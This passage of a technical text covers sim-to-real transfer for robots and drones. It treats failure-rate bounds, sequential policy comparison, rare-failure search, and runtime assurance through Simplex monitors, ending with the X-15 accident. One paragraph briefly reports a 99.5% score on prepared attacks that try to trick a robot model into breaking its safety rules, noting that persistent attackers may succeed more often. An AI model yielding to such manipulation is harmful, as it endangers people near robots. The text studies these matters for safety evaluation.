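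They then trained walking policies with three different motor models, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. With the ideal model, the robot fell before completing a step. It also fell with a conventional model that the team had spent more than a week tuning. In both cases its limbs shook violently, probably because the models did not capture the delays. With the learned model, the robot walked for five minutes without a failure. A separate running policy reached 1.58 m/s in simulation and 1.5 m/s on the robot, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record.

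The comparison is strong evidence for the motor model because the team changed nothing else. The policies also kept working for three months, despite wear, equipment changes of about 2 kilograms, and a replacement drive with a spring three times stiffer. Some of this robustness probably came from training on 30 versions of the robot with different masses and dimensions. The method's main drawback is that it needs torque measurements at the joints, which many cheaper robots can't provide.

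### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization trains one policy on many simulated machines. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, and the simulator draws new values ξ for each episode. Training then aims to

maximize the average of J(policy, ξ) over the random values of ξ

where J is the total reward. This needs little or no data from the real machine, but the policy has to suit machines that don't exist. If the cart's simulated brakes range from 1.5 to 2 m/s² with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, a policy that always stops must allow 1.53 metres at 2 m/s. On a cart with perfect brakes, over half a metre of that is wasted caution.

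The average can also hide crashes. If the cart's deceleration is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2 m/s² and there is no delay, a policy that starts braking 1.2 metres from the wall crashes a third of the simulated carts. Training may still produce this policy if the reward for short journeys outweighs the crash penalty.

In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) randomized a racing drone's physical parameters widely, mostly by 30% to 50%. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the nominal model by more than 30%, and the drone stayed stable. The team trained several policies with different randomization ranges and rewards, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable policy completed 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from development or hardware problems.

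Simulation predicted the drone's lap times well but its crash rate poorly. Some of the real crashes came from errors in the camera-based position estimate, which the simulator did not model. The poor crash prediction is a serious limitation for a safety assessment, which depends on the crash rate.

### Learning the remaining error from real runs

Another approach keeps the simulator and adds a learned correction to its predictions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this for a drone called Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They first trained a policy in simulation, then used it to fly the drone with position data from motion-capture cameras around the track. They used data from three runs, about 50 seconds of flight, to learn two corrections.

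A Gaussian process modelled the errors in the drone's estimates of its position, speed and orientation. The simulator, which already included the battery's voltage drop, corrected its accelerations using the average error at the five most similar recorded moments. The controller continued training in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as in its original training, and the drone then flew with only its onboard sensors. A second round of data collection and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

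Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and two because it was slower. Crashing in at least 8 of 25 races did not stop Swift from beating champions, but that crash rate would be unacceptable near people.

In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy measurements, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a lap, while Swift's could. MonoRace later used domain randomization and succeeded on a real track. The drones, the randomization ranges and the policies' commands all differed, so these results don't show which method is better. Swift's correction was specific to its track and sensors, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the drone can fail if the lighting changes.

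Collecting the data can damage a larger robot. Gao and colleagues wanted to learn a correction Δ to the commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid:

next state = f_sim(s, u + Δ(s, u))

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ learns to weaken the simulated commands, and the policy then trains with those weaker commands. A correction for all 23 joints needed over 400 recorded motions. The jumps and kicks overheated the motors and two robots broke, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. This reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres on a kick in the data, and from 159 to 112 millimetres on a motion that was not in the data.

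### Adapting during operation

A policy can also estimate the machine's properties while it runs. In rapid motor adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, the policy trains in simulation with a compact description of the true physical conditions. A second network learns to infer that description from recent states and commands, because the real robot has no direct access to it. The policy can then adapt to a new load or a slippery floor without retraining.

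Adaptation helps only if the evidence arrives early enough. If a cart first brakes one metre from the wall, its controller will detect weak brakes too late, whereas a short brake test three metres away would leave time to slow down. A faulty speed sensor could also make the brakes look stronger than they are. A cautious controller would tighten its limits as soon as the brakes seem weak, but relax them only after repeated good measurements and never beyond a fixed bound.

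### Racing drones and walking robots in 2025 and 2026

Swift needed motion capture to collect its training data. In April 2025, MonoRace won a competition in Abu Dhabi that allowed no external tracking at any stage. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor, reached 28 m/s (about 100 km/h) and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls this the first win by an AI-controlled drone over human pilots in an international competition. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that another drone was competitive with a champion pilot in an arena without tracking equipment.

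Randomizing mass or drag in simulation could not have covered the hardware problems at the competition. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the resulting errors caused several crashes. The team added a check that replaced the bad readings with predictions from the drone's model. The policy that won the time trial completed two of four flights before this change and three of three after it. This is encouraging, but seven flights are far too few to establish a failure rate. Long camera cables also picked up interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. The drone could finish the course with half its images corrupted, but two of the ten flights ended in crashes.

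In the championship's next season, the fastest autonomous lap took 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026). A human pilot still won the final five heats to four. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that the autonomous drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. A researcher from the losing team said the team had trained with disturbances but discovered some problems only after a flight.

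Research groups now routinely train legged robots in simulation and get them to walk on hardware. Bjelonic and colleagues used their procedure on three main robots and ten others, including humanoids. Fast whole-body motion on humanoids is harder, as the two broken G1s suggest.

### A staged procedure for first runs

A team should let the policy control more of the machine, or test it under harder conditions, only after the result of each earlier test has matched its prediction. The team should write down the prediction and the stopping criteria before each test, when nobody is under pressure to continue.

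| Stage | Faults it can reveal | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Feed logged sensor data to the policy, with the motors off | Wrong units, reversed signs, mixed-up joints | A command exceeds its limit or jumps without cause |
| Hardware in the loop: the real control computer runs a simulated machine | Late commands, software differences | The longest delay exceeds the longest in training |
| Move single motors, then the suspended machine | Friction, position offsets, weak motors | The motion leaves the predicted range |
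| Run on the ground with a slack tether, at low speed | Contact and balance errors | The tether has to catch the machine, or oscillations grow |
| Widen one condition at a time | Effects of speed, load, heat and battery | The machine breaks a limit, or the gap grows faster than predicted |

Logged data can't show how the machine would react to the new policy's commands, because the recorded motion came from a different controller. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the machine does respond to the policy's commands, but its physics is still simulated. This testing is most useful for measuring delay, and the team should look at the longest delay as well as the average.

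Bjelonic and colleagues tested in a similar order, starting with a single drive, then a suspended robot, then walking on the ground. One bench test with a heavy load and strong position control broke a lever, but a failure there does less damage than one on a walking robot. To protect the joints, their software reduced the torque pushing a joint towards its end stop, down to zero when the joint reached the stop. They also trained the policy with this protection in simulation.

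Balance control should stay off while the robot is suspended, because the robot could flail, as a humanoid did on its frame in 2025. Once the robot is standing, the tether or gantry should hang slack and catch it only if it falls.

Reduced torque limits the damage an arm can do, but a walking robot may need full torque to catch itself, so the team should first try the lower limit in simulation. Limiting speed is usually safer, and it also makes delay matter less. Hwangbo and colleagues slowly raised ANYmal's commanded speed to 1.6 m/s, then brought it back to zero after ten metres. Kaufmann's team changed the sensing in stages, flying with motion capture before relying on the drone's own sensors.

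For the cart with weak, late brakes, a speed test in an open hall would go like this:

| Speed (m/s) | Predicted stopping distance (m) | Actual distance (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 0.53 |

The first run takes twice the predicted distance, so the team should pause testing and find out why. If the team looks only at the seven centimetres, it may dismiss the error as small.

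The machine should go back to an earlier stage after a repair or software update. MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle often changed after a crash or repair. The team then flew one of its safer policies around the track and used the images to correct the camera angles before racing again.

### Whether a measured gap holds elsewhere

Suppose the cart's team adds the seven centimetres it measured at 0.5 m/s as a safety margin at every speed. At 2 m/s, the cart would then start braking 1.07 metres from the wall and hit it at about 1.2 m/s. If the team instead fits the brake strength and the delay to tests at several speeds, it can correctly predict the stopping distance at 2 m/s. This works only if the strength and the delay stay the same as the speed rises, which they would not if the brakes got hot.

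Experiments on robots also show that the gap between simulation and hardware changes with the motion. The average error of Hwangbo's motor model rose from 0.74 to 0.97 newton-metres when the data came from the trained walking policies. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) found that separate corrections for different groups of humanoid motions fitted better than one general correction. Gao's ankle correction helped on a motion outside its data, but one success doesn't bound the error on other motions.

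Several methods aim to turn a measured gap between simulation and hardware into a guarantee. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap, then tests the controller in a simulator with added disturbances of that size. The controllers succeeded in all the hardware demonstrations, on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a shared robot testbed. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the range of starting states and parameters sampled in simulation.

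*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) compares methods that assume a maximum gap between simulation and reality with methods that estimate the gap from paired trials, in which the real and simulated robots attempt the same task from the same start. Assuming a larger gap makes the resulting bound looser, but assuming too small a gap can make it false. With paired trials, a consistent error matters less than an erratic one. It is easy to correct a simulator that always predicts a stopping distance 20 centimetres too short, but hard to correct one that is right on average but varies by 20 centimetres either way. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) calculates how much confidence in a simulated result falls as the gap grows, but the user has to specify the gap.

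To cover states that nobody tested, a method needs an assumption about how quickly the gap can change. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap for every state and command, with a stated confidence, using a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on that rate of change. In its simplest form:

gap at x ≤ gap at a tested state + L × distance between the states

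Suppose the cart's braking is 0.5 m/s² below nominal at 1 m/s, and this shortfall grows by at most L = 0.2 m/s² for each extra metre per second. At 2 m/s the shortfall is then at most 0.7 m/s², so the brakes deliver at least 1.3 m/s² and, with the 0.1-second delay, the cart needs at most 1.74 metres to stop. An oil patch would break the assumption about L, and no number of runs on a dry floor would reveal the right value. The same is true of the length scale of a Gaussian process. The team has to test on oil or keep the cart away from it. The number of runs needed in each condition is a separate, statistical question.

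## Estimating how often the controller fails

The braking cart's team ran its policy 50 times on the real cart, and the cart never touched the wall. A policy that crashes once in 50 runs on average would still have a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a crash. Fifty clean runs therefore show only that the crash rate is probably below some limit, not that it is zero.

### What a clean record shows

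Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Fifty clean runs give a bound of about 6%, and the team's 1,000 clean runs in simulation give 0.3% for the simulated cart. Failures raise the bound, because the 3 becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two, and 10.5 with five.

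Even a perfect test record leaves a wide range of possible failure rates. In *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), robot arms learned from human demonstrations and then from practice, and completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% per episode for the mixture of tasks. At least one task had 125 episodes or fewer, so its bound is 2.4% or higher. One of the robots also ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure, which is compatible with an average of one failure every two and a half hours.

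When a policy fails often, the exact binomial interval gives both a lower and an upper limit on its success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 humanoid episodes, which gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 71%. If the true success rate were 51%, there would be about a 2.5% chance of 61 or more successes, and if it were 71%, about the same chance of 61 or fewer. The interval applies to new episodes of the same ten tasks. It is a much less reliable guide to an eleventh task, because the model's success rate varied widely between tasks.

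The assumption that fails most often is that the runs are independent. Ten runs from the same starting position on the same afternoon may give little more information than one. The mix of test conditions also matters. If 1,000 runs had no failures but the floor was wet in only 20 of them, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% overall but 14% for wet floors, and the 14% bound is the one that applies to a customer with a wet floor.

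### From trials to operating hours

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). After T hours of testing without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/T per hour.

Agility Robotics operates its Digit humanoids at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Agility does not state how many dangerous failures occurred. Even if there were none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in two and a half years of continuous operation. That is within performance level a, the lowest grade for a safety function. The hours also come from earlier models that had to work behind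 barriers, so they don't measure how often the robot would have hit someone standing next to it.

To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a fleet needs about three million hours without a failure. A hundred robots running around the clock would take nearly three and a half years. If their true rate were only just below 10⁻⁶, they would probably not pass, since a fleet with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ has a 5% chance of completing those hours without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be almost 30 times lower than the one the team wants to demonstrate.

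Software updates make this harder. A new policy is a different controller, so hours run under the old policy count only if the team can argue that the change did not matter. If the hundred robots get a new policy every three months, each version collects about 219,000 hours, and the best possible bound is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

Hardware engineers calculate a safety function's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) from the failure rates of its components and the chance that two fail together, instead of measuring it in long tests. A neural network has no components with known failure rates, so engineers can't calculate a learned policy's PFHD this way.

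A team can get more from each run by recording how close the machine came to failing. Suppose a cart stops 20 centimetres from the wall on average, with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. A collision would be five standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million if the distances are normally distributed. Fifty runs are enough to estimate the average and the spread, but not to show that the distribution is still normal that far out. A patch of oil, for example, could make a collision much more likely than the estimate. The distances are more useful as a warning, because a team that sees them shrinking from week to week can act before a crash.

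### Comparing two policies with few trials

A team often has to decide whether a new policy is better than the old one. If the difference is large, this takes fewer trials than a safety claim. An easy mistake is to run ten trials of each policy, see no clear winner and run ten more, because each extra test is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. If two policies are equally good and the team applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points during the trials, it will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time.

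*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets the team look at the results after every pair of trials. Before starting, the team fixes the error rate it will accept and the maximum number of trials. A computer then works out, for every possible tally of successes, whether to stop and declare one of the policies better or to continue. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials, so with a 5% error rate and at most 50 trials per policy, each step may add 0.1 percentage points. At each step, the computer assigns a winner to as many tallies as that allowance permits. It calculates the error for equally good policies, because a false winner is most likely in that case.

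STEP saves more trials when the difference between policies is larger. On a towel-folding task, a policy trained for longer succeeded in 92% of 50 trials and an earlier version in 56%. STEP would have stopped after 19 trials of each policy with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so the higher maximum added only four trials of each. On a task of putting a carrot on a plate, two published models scored 68% and 76%, and 100 trials of each were not enough to decide between them. A fixed-size test would need about 490 trials of each, by the usual formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

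Dangerous failures are rarer than ordinary task failures, so comparing how often two policies cause them takes more trials. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 4,700 trials of each policy. A test large enough to show that a new policy is better at folding towels may be far too small to show whether it is also more likely to hit someone.

Statistics can't correct for a biased trial. An evaluator who hopes the new policy wins may lay out a towel more neatly for it or give it longer before stopping a run. Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes one of the more careful protocols. To find out whether a robot policy benefits from first training on many tasks, the researchers trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned them for one task. They then compared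 these with policies trained on that task alone.

The evaluators ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. They grouped the trials into bundles. For each bundle, the evaluator arranged the objects by matching the live camera picture to a stored image of the desired scene, then ran every policy once from that arrangement. The order was random, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. A change in the lighting would therefore affect all the policies about equally. The evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them.

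Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better than single-task policies on real robots and in simulation. The advantage was clearer in unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned policies were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions. On a real robot setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

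The design suits comparisons but is a poor basis for estimating a controller's absolute failure rate. The researchers aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see, and 25 successes in 50 trials leave an interval of 36% to 64%. The averages also hide odd failures. On a simulated cup-turning task, one fine-tuned policy did not move at all in 89 of 200 runs. Freezing is harmless for a bolted-down arm but could be dangerous for a robot carrying something hot.

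### Searching for rare failures

Waiting for rare failures to happen by chance is wasteful even in simulation. Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate over N runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that failed

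Suppose the cart's policy starts to brake 1.33 metres from the wall at 2 m/s, so the cart crashes if its brakes deliver less than 1.5 m/s². Across the fleet, braking follows a normal distribution with an average of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.125. A crash therefore requires braking at least four standard deviations below average, which happens in about one run in 32,000. If the simulator instead centres the distribution on 1.5 m/s², half the runs crash. To correct for this shift, a crash at exactly 1.5 m/s² counts as 1/3,000 of a crash, and crashes with weaker brakes count for less. About 450 of these runs estimate the crash rate to within 10% (one standard error), whereas ordinary simulation would need about 3.2 million.

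The estimate is precise only for the distribution the team assumed. If the true standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.125, the crash rate would be more than 13 times higher, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the error. The method can also completely miss a cause of crashes. A test that concentrates on weak brakes seldom includes brakes that respond late, so it may give a low failure rate with a small error bar even when delay causes most of the real crashes.

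Adaptive stress testing looks for causes the team did not think of. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. As in adversarial training, a learner chooses the disturbances, but the policy under test stays fixed. The learner's reward is

Σ log p(disturbance) + bonus for a failure − penalty for the distance by which it missed

The sum penalises improbable disturbances, so the learner searches for the most likely way to cause a crash rather than the most violent. For the cart, it could find a crash in which the brakes are only two standard deviations weak instead of four. Such brakes still deliver 1.75 m/s², but with a delay of 0.1 seconds the cart needs 1.34 metres to stop, one centimetre more than it has. If a delay that long is about as unusual as brakes that weak, the combination is some 55 times more likely than the extreme brake fault. The cart would stop in time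 with either of these smaller faults alone, so a designer who tested them separately would have missed the crash.

The search produces examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often they occur. To estimate the rate, the team can centre an importance sampling run on the failures it finds. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be good or the learner may be weak, and the team can't easily tell which. An easy way to detect a weak learner is to plant a known fault and check whether the search finds it.

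### Testing policies in generated video

Both methods need a simulator that reproduces the dangerous situations. Physics simulators require someone to model every object, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a video generator as the simulator instead. They took Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and the robot's next series of poses, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would record. The policy responds to those images with new commands, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

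The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. For ordinary scenes they used eight versions of a policy and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so they can't replace rates measured on the robot.

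They then edited the scenes by changing the background, adding soft toys as distractions or replacing the object the robot had to handle, and built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and distracting toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The videos also showed one reason the policy failed, which was that it reached for a familiar banana when asked to pick up an unfamiliar brush.

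Choromanski and colleagues tested safety in simulated scenes that a language model helped generate, each with a hazard and an ambiguous request. Told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. When they rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. This is good evidence that simulation can reveal real dangers without endangering anyone. But they had selected the scenes for their hazards, so the results can't show how often the robot would do such things in a kitchen.

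The generator makes mistakes that a physics engine would not. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects is still unreliable, and eight seconds is too short to show a fault that builds up over minutes. The simulator could also fail to show a particular danger, for instance by generating a cup that never slips, even though its errors lower the predicted success rate on average and so might make it seem cautious.

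### Adding simulated runs to real ones

Simulated runs are cheap but biased, while real runs are unbiased but few. Paired trials of the robot and the simulator allow a team to combine them:

estimate = average of all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a robot arm drops its part in 27% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, the real arm drops it 30 times and the simulated arm 28 times, and the outcomes differ in only four runs. Adding the difference of two percentage points to the simulated rate gives an estimate of 29%. Its standard error is about 2 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 real runs alone. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take roughly 400 more real runs.

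The simulator improves the estimate when its failures tend to match the real ones. If they were unrelated, the correction would be so noisy that the team would do better to ignore the simulator. The paired runs also have to come from the same mixture of conditions as the other runs.

The method helps much less with rare failures. If neither the real arm nor the simulated one injures anyone in 100 paired runs, the correction is zero, which makes the simulator look perfect even though, by the rule of three, the real arm could still cause an injury that the simulator misses in up to 3% of runs. A million more simulated runs would not reduce that figure. For dangerous failures, it is more useful to search in simulation and then use the real trials to test the scenes where the search found problems, with props in place of people.

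### What 96% on a car production line measures

Published results from industry rarely include the details these calculations need. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot commands. The most quoted result is a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. This was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line.

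Calculating the uncertainty in a 96% success rate requires the number of trials. If the controller succeeded in 48 of 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval would be 86% to 99.5%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval would be about 95% to 97%. The pace of the line matters as much to the factory. If each attempt is one bracket and the line needs one a minute, a 4% failure rate means a missing or misplaced bracket every 25 minutes on average.

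The figure also covers only one task. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that the same model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took a hanging cup down and set it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance fell only slightly on the move to the real line, but gives no figure for the drop.

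Like the 61% in the humanoid test, the 96% is the share of tasks completed, whether safely or not. The rate of dangerous events could be far below 4%, but the 96% sets no upper limit on it. Google DeepMind designs its models to stop when people enter the robot's working area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The same launch included a score of 99.5% on a new test of whether people can trick a robot's model into breaking its safety rules. According to 凤凰网, the score is for Gemini 4 Argon, a different model from the one that moves the arms. The score is the share of a few hundred prepared attacks that Argon resisted, so an attacker who can keep trying may succeed much more often than once in 200.

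### Proofs on models or tests at scale

Engineers disagree about whether to rely more on proofs or on operating hours when a learned controller could hurt someone. Those who favor proofs argue that no company will collect three million failure-free hours before its first sale, and that the next software update would reset the count. A proof covers every state in its region, including states that a fleet might reach once in a century.

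People who trust large-scale testing answer that the proof covers only a model of the machine, and real machines fail because of things the model leaves out. A stability proof would not have revealed the sensor faults that brought down the racing drone in Abu Dhabi. Proofs are also feasible only for small machines, so requiring one for a humanoid means asking for evidence nobody can supply. Tests work on any machine and don't require a theory of why it fails.

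The strongest reply from advocates of proof is that testing also relies on assumptions, but leaves them unstated. Anyone who applies last year's failure rate to next year assumes that the floors, loads and people will stay the same. A proof at least lists its assumptions, such as brakes that reach a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² within 0.1 seconds, and an engineer can check them one by one. Advocates of testing can best respond that the list is never complete and that only real-world operation reveals the missing assumptions.

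Much of the dispute comes down to where the remaining risk lies, and one inequality separates the two parts:

chance of a crash ≤ chance that an assumption fails + chance of a crash while all of them hold

A valid proof makes the last term zero. Testing then only has to bound the chance that an assumption fails, which is often easier to measure than the chance of a crash. A thousand carts testing their brakes daily in an open space produce 365,000 deceleration measurements a year. If none is below 1.5 m/s², the bound is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per test, and the tests reveal a weak brake before the cart hits a wall. Proof is therefore the better foundation for a small machine with a simple safety filter.

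No such proof exists for a walking robot in a crowded warehouse, and one would have to make assumptions about how people behave. Most of the evidence for the robot's safety therefore has to come from tests, and early on there are too few hours of testing to establish a low upper bound on the failure rate. The operator can start with a few robots, keep people out of reach while the hours accumulate, and let people closer only as the bound falls.

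## Taking over from the controller and stopping the machine

A robot that has just started work has too few operating hours to show that its policy rarely fails dangerously, so its operator has to plan for such failures. Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller in operation and handing control to a trusted backup when needed. The backup can be far worse than the policy at the robot's job, because it only has to bring the machine to a safe condition. For the braking cart, the backup is a single instruction to apply the brakes fully.

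### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha and colleagues. An advanced controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine. Engineers don't have to trust it, because a backup controller that is simple enough for them to verify can take over. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

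A safety filter changes each command as little as possible, whereas a Simplex system switches from the main controller to a backup. Switching interrupts the task more, but engineers can test the backup on its own, for instance by braking the cart from every speed it can reach. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) include human pilots among the controllers that such a system can guard. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. For example, a cart whose policy triggers the backup on every trip would be safe but would never complete a delivery.

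*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this design as the layer that protects the system during operation. Earlier tests supply the known failure modes and the monitor's thresholds, and formal verification supplies the limits to enforce.

The backup controller needs a safe condition to bring the machine to, such as a full stop for a cart. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup might fly it in a circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft's backup might move it to an orbit that stays clear of other objects. A walking robot is more like the aircraft, because even standing still takes continuous control.

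### Switching while the backup can still succeed

A machine can leave its safe set before it hits anything, so a monitor that checks only for collisions will hand over to the backup too late. The switching rule has to check whether the backup would still succeed if it took over at the next check.

Take the cart with weak, late brakes, which slow it at 1.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s it needs 1.53 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart travels another 20 centimetres between checks, so the backup has to take over at 1.73 metres. The policy might also accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check. The distance is then

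0.205 m until the next check + 0.21 m during the brake delay + 1.47 m of braking = 1.89 m

If the monitor switched to the backup only when the cart was 1 metre from the wall, the cart would hit the wall even though the backup worked as designed.

The designer can compute the safe set in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the state is inside it. Or the computer can simulate the backup from the current state at every step, much as a predictive safety filter checks for a safe path. Simulation suits machines with many state variables and changing surroundings. It checks only a finite number of moments along the path, so it could miss a brief violation between them, but Hobbs and colleagues consider the method accurate enough for most practical purposes.

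Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that runtime checks can also replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. The backup can then be a controller that works well but is hard to verify, such as MPC or a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks avoided collisions within groups of simulated F-16s, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. With this approach, safety depends on the runtime checks being correct and finishing in time.

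### Handing control back to the policy

After a takeover, an unlatched system returns control to the policy as soon as the machine is back in the safe set. This can cause chattering, as happens in a filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set. A latched system leaves the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as a person pressing a reset button.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to the neural network, which it retrains during operation to reduce its unsafe commands. They tested it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on the controller of an artificial pancreas. After retraining, the backup and the monitor still protect the machine, but the earlier test results no longer show how often they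 will have to intervene.

A latched stop is the better default for a robot near people, because a takeover means something went wrong, and someone should find out what before the robot moves again.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gains, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces to correct an error. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains the method. The MH-96 measured oscillations in its own output at around half a cycle per second, where the designers expected instability to appear. It lowered the gains if the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised them otherwise. This kept the gains as high as possible, and therefore close to the point of instability. Pilots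 generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

On 15 November 1967, this aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a scientific experiment began to arc. Nobody had tested the motor in such thin air. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights, but ground control repeatedly told him the flight looked good.

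The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin. Adams got out of the spin but was then in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, swinging the control surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

A minute and a half before the oscillation began, Adams had switched to direct manual control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 at the same time but apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues conclude that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

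Investigators emphasize different factors. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 could not recover, but a modern adaptive controller could. Their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers is too strong, because the 80% is an assumption and their simulation did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the untested motor and on ground control, which could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

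NASA (2015) adds that engineers had considered the oscillation harmless because they looked at it separately from other faults. A classical method of predicting oscillations explained this one, and designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

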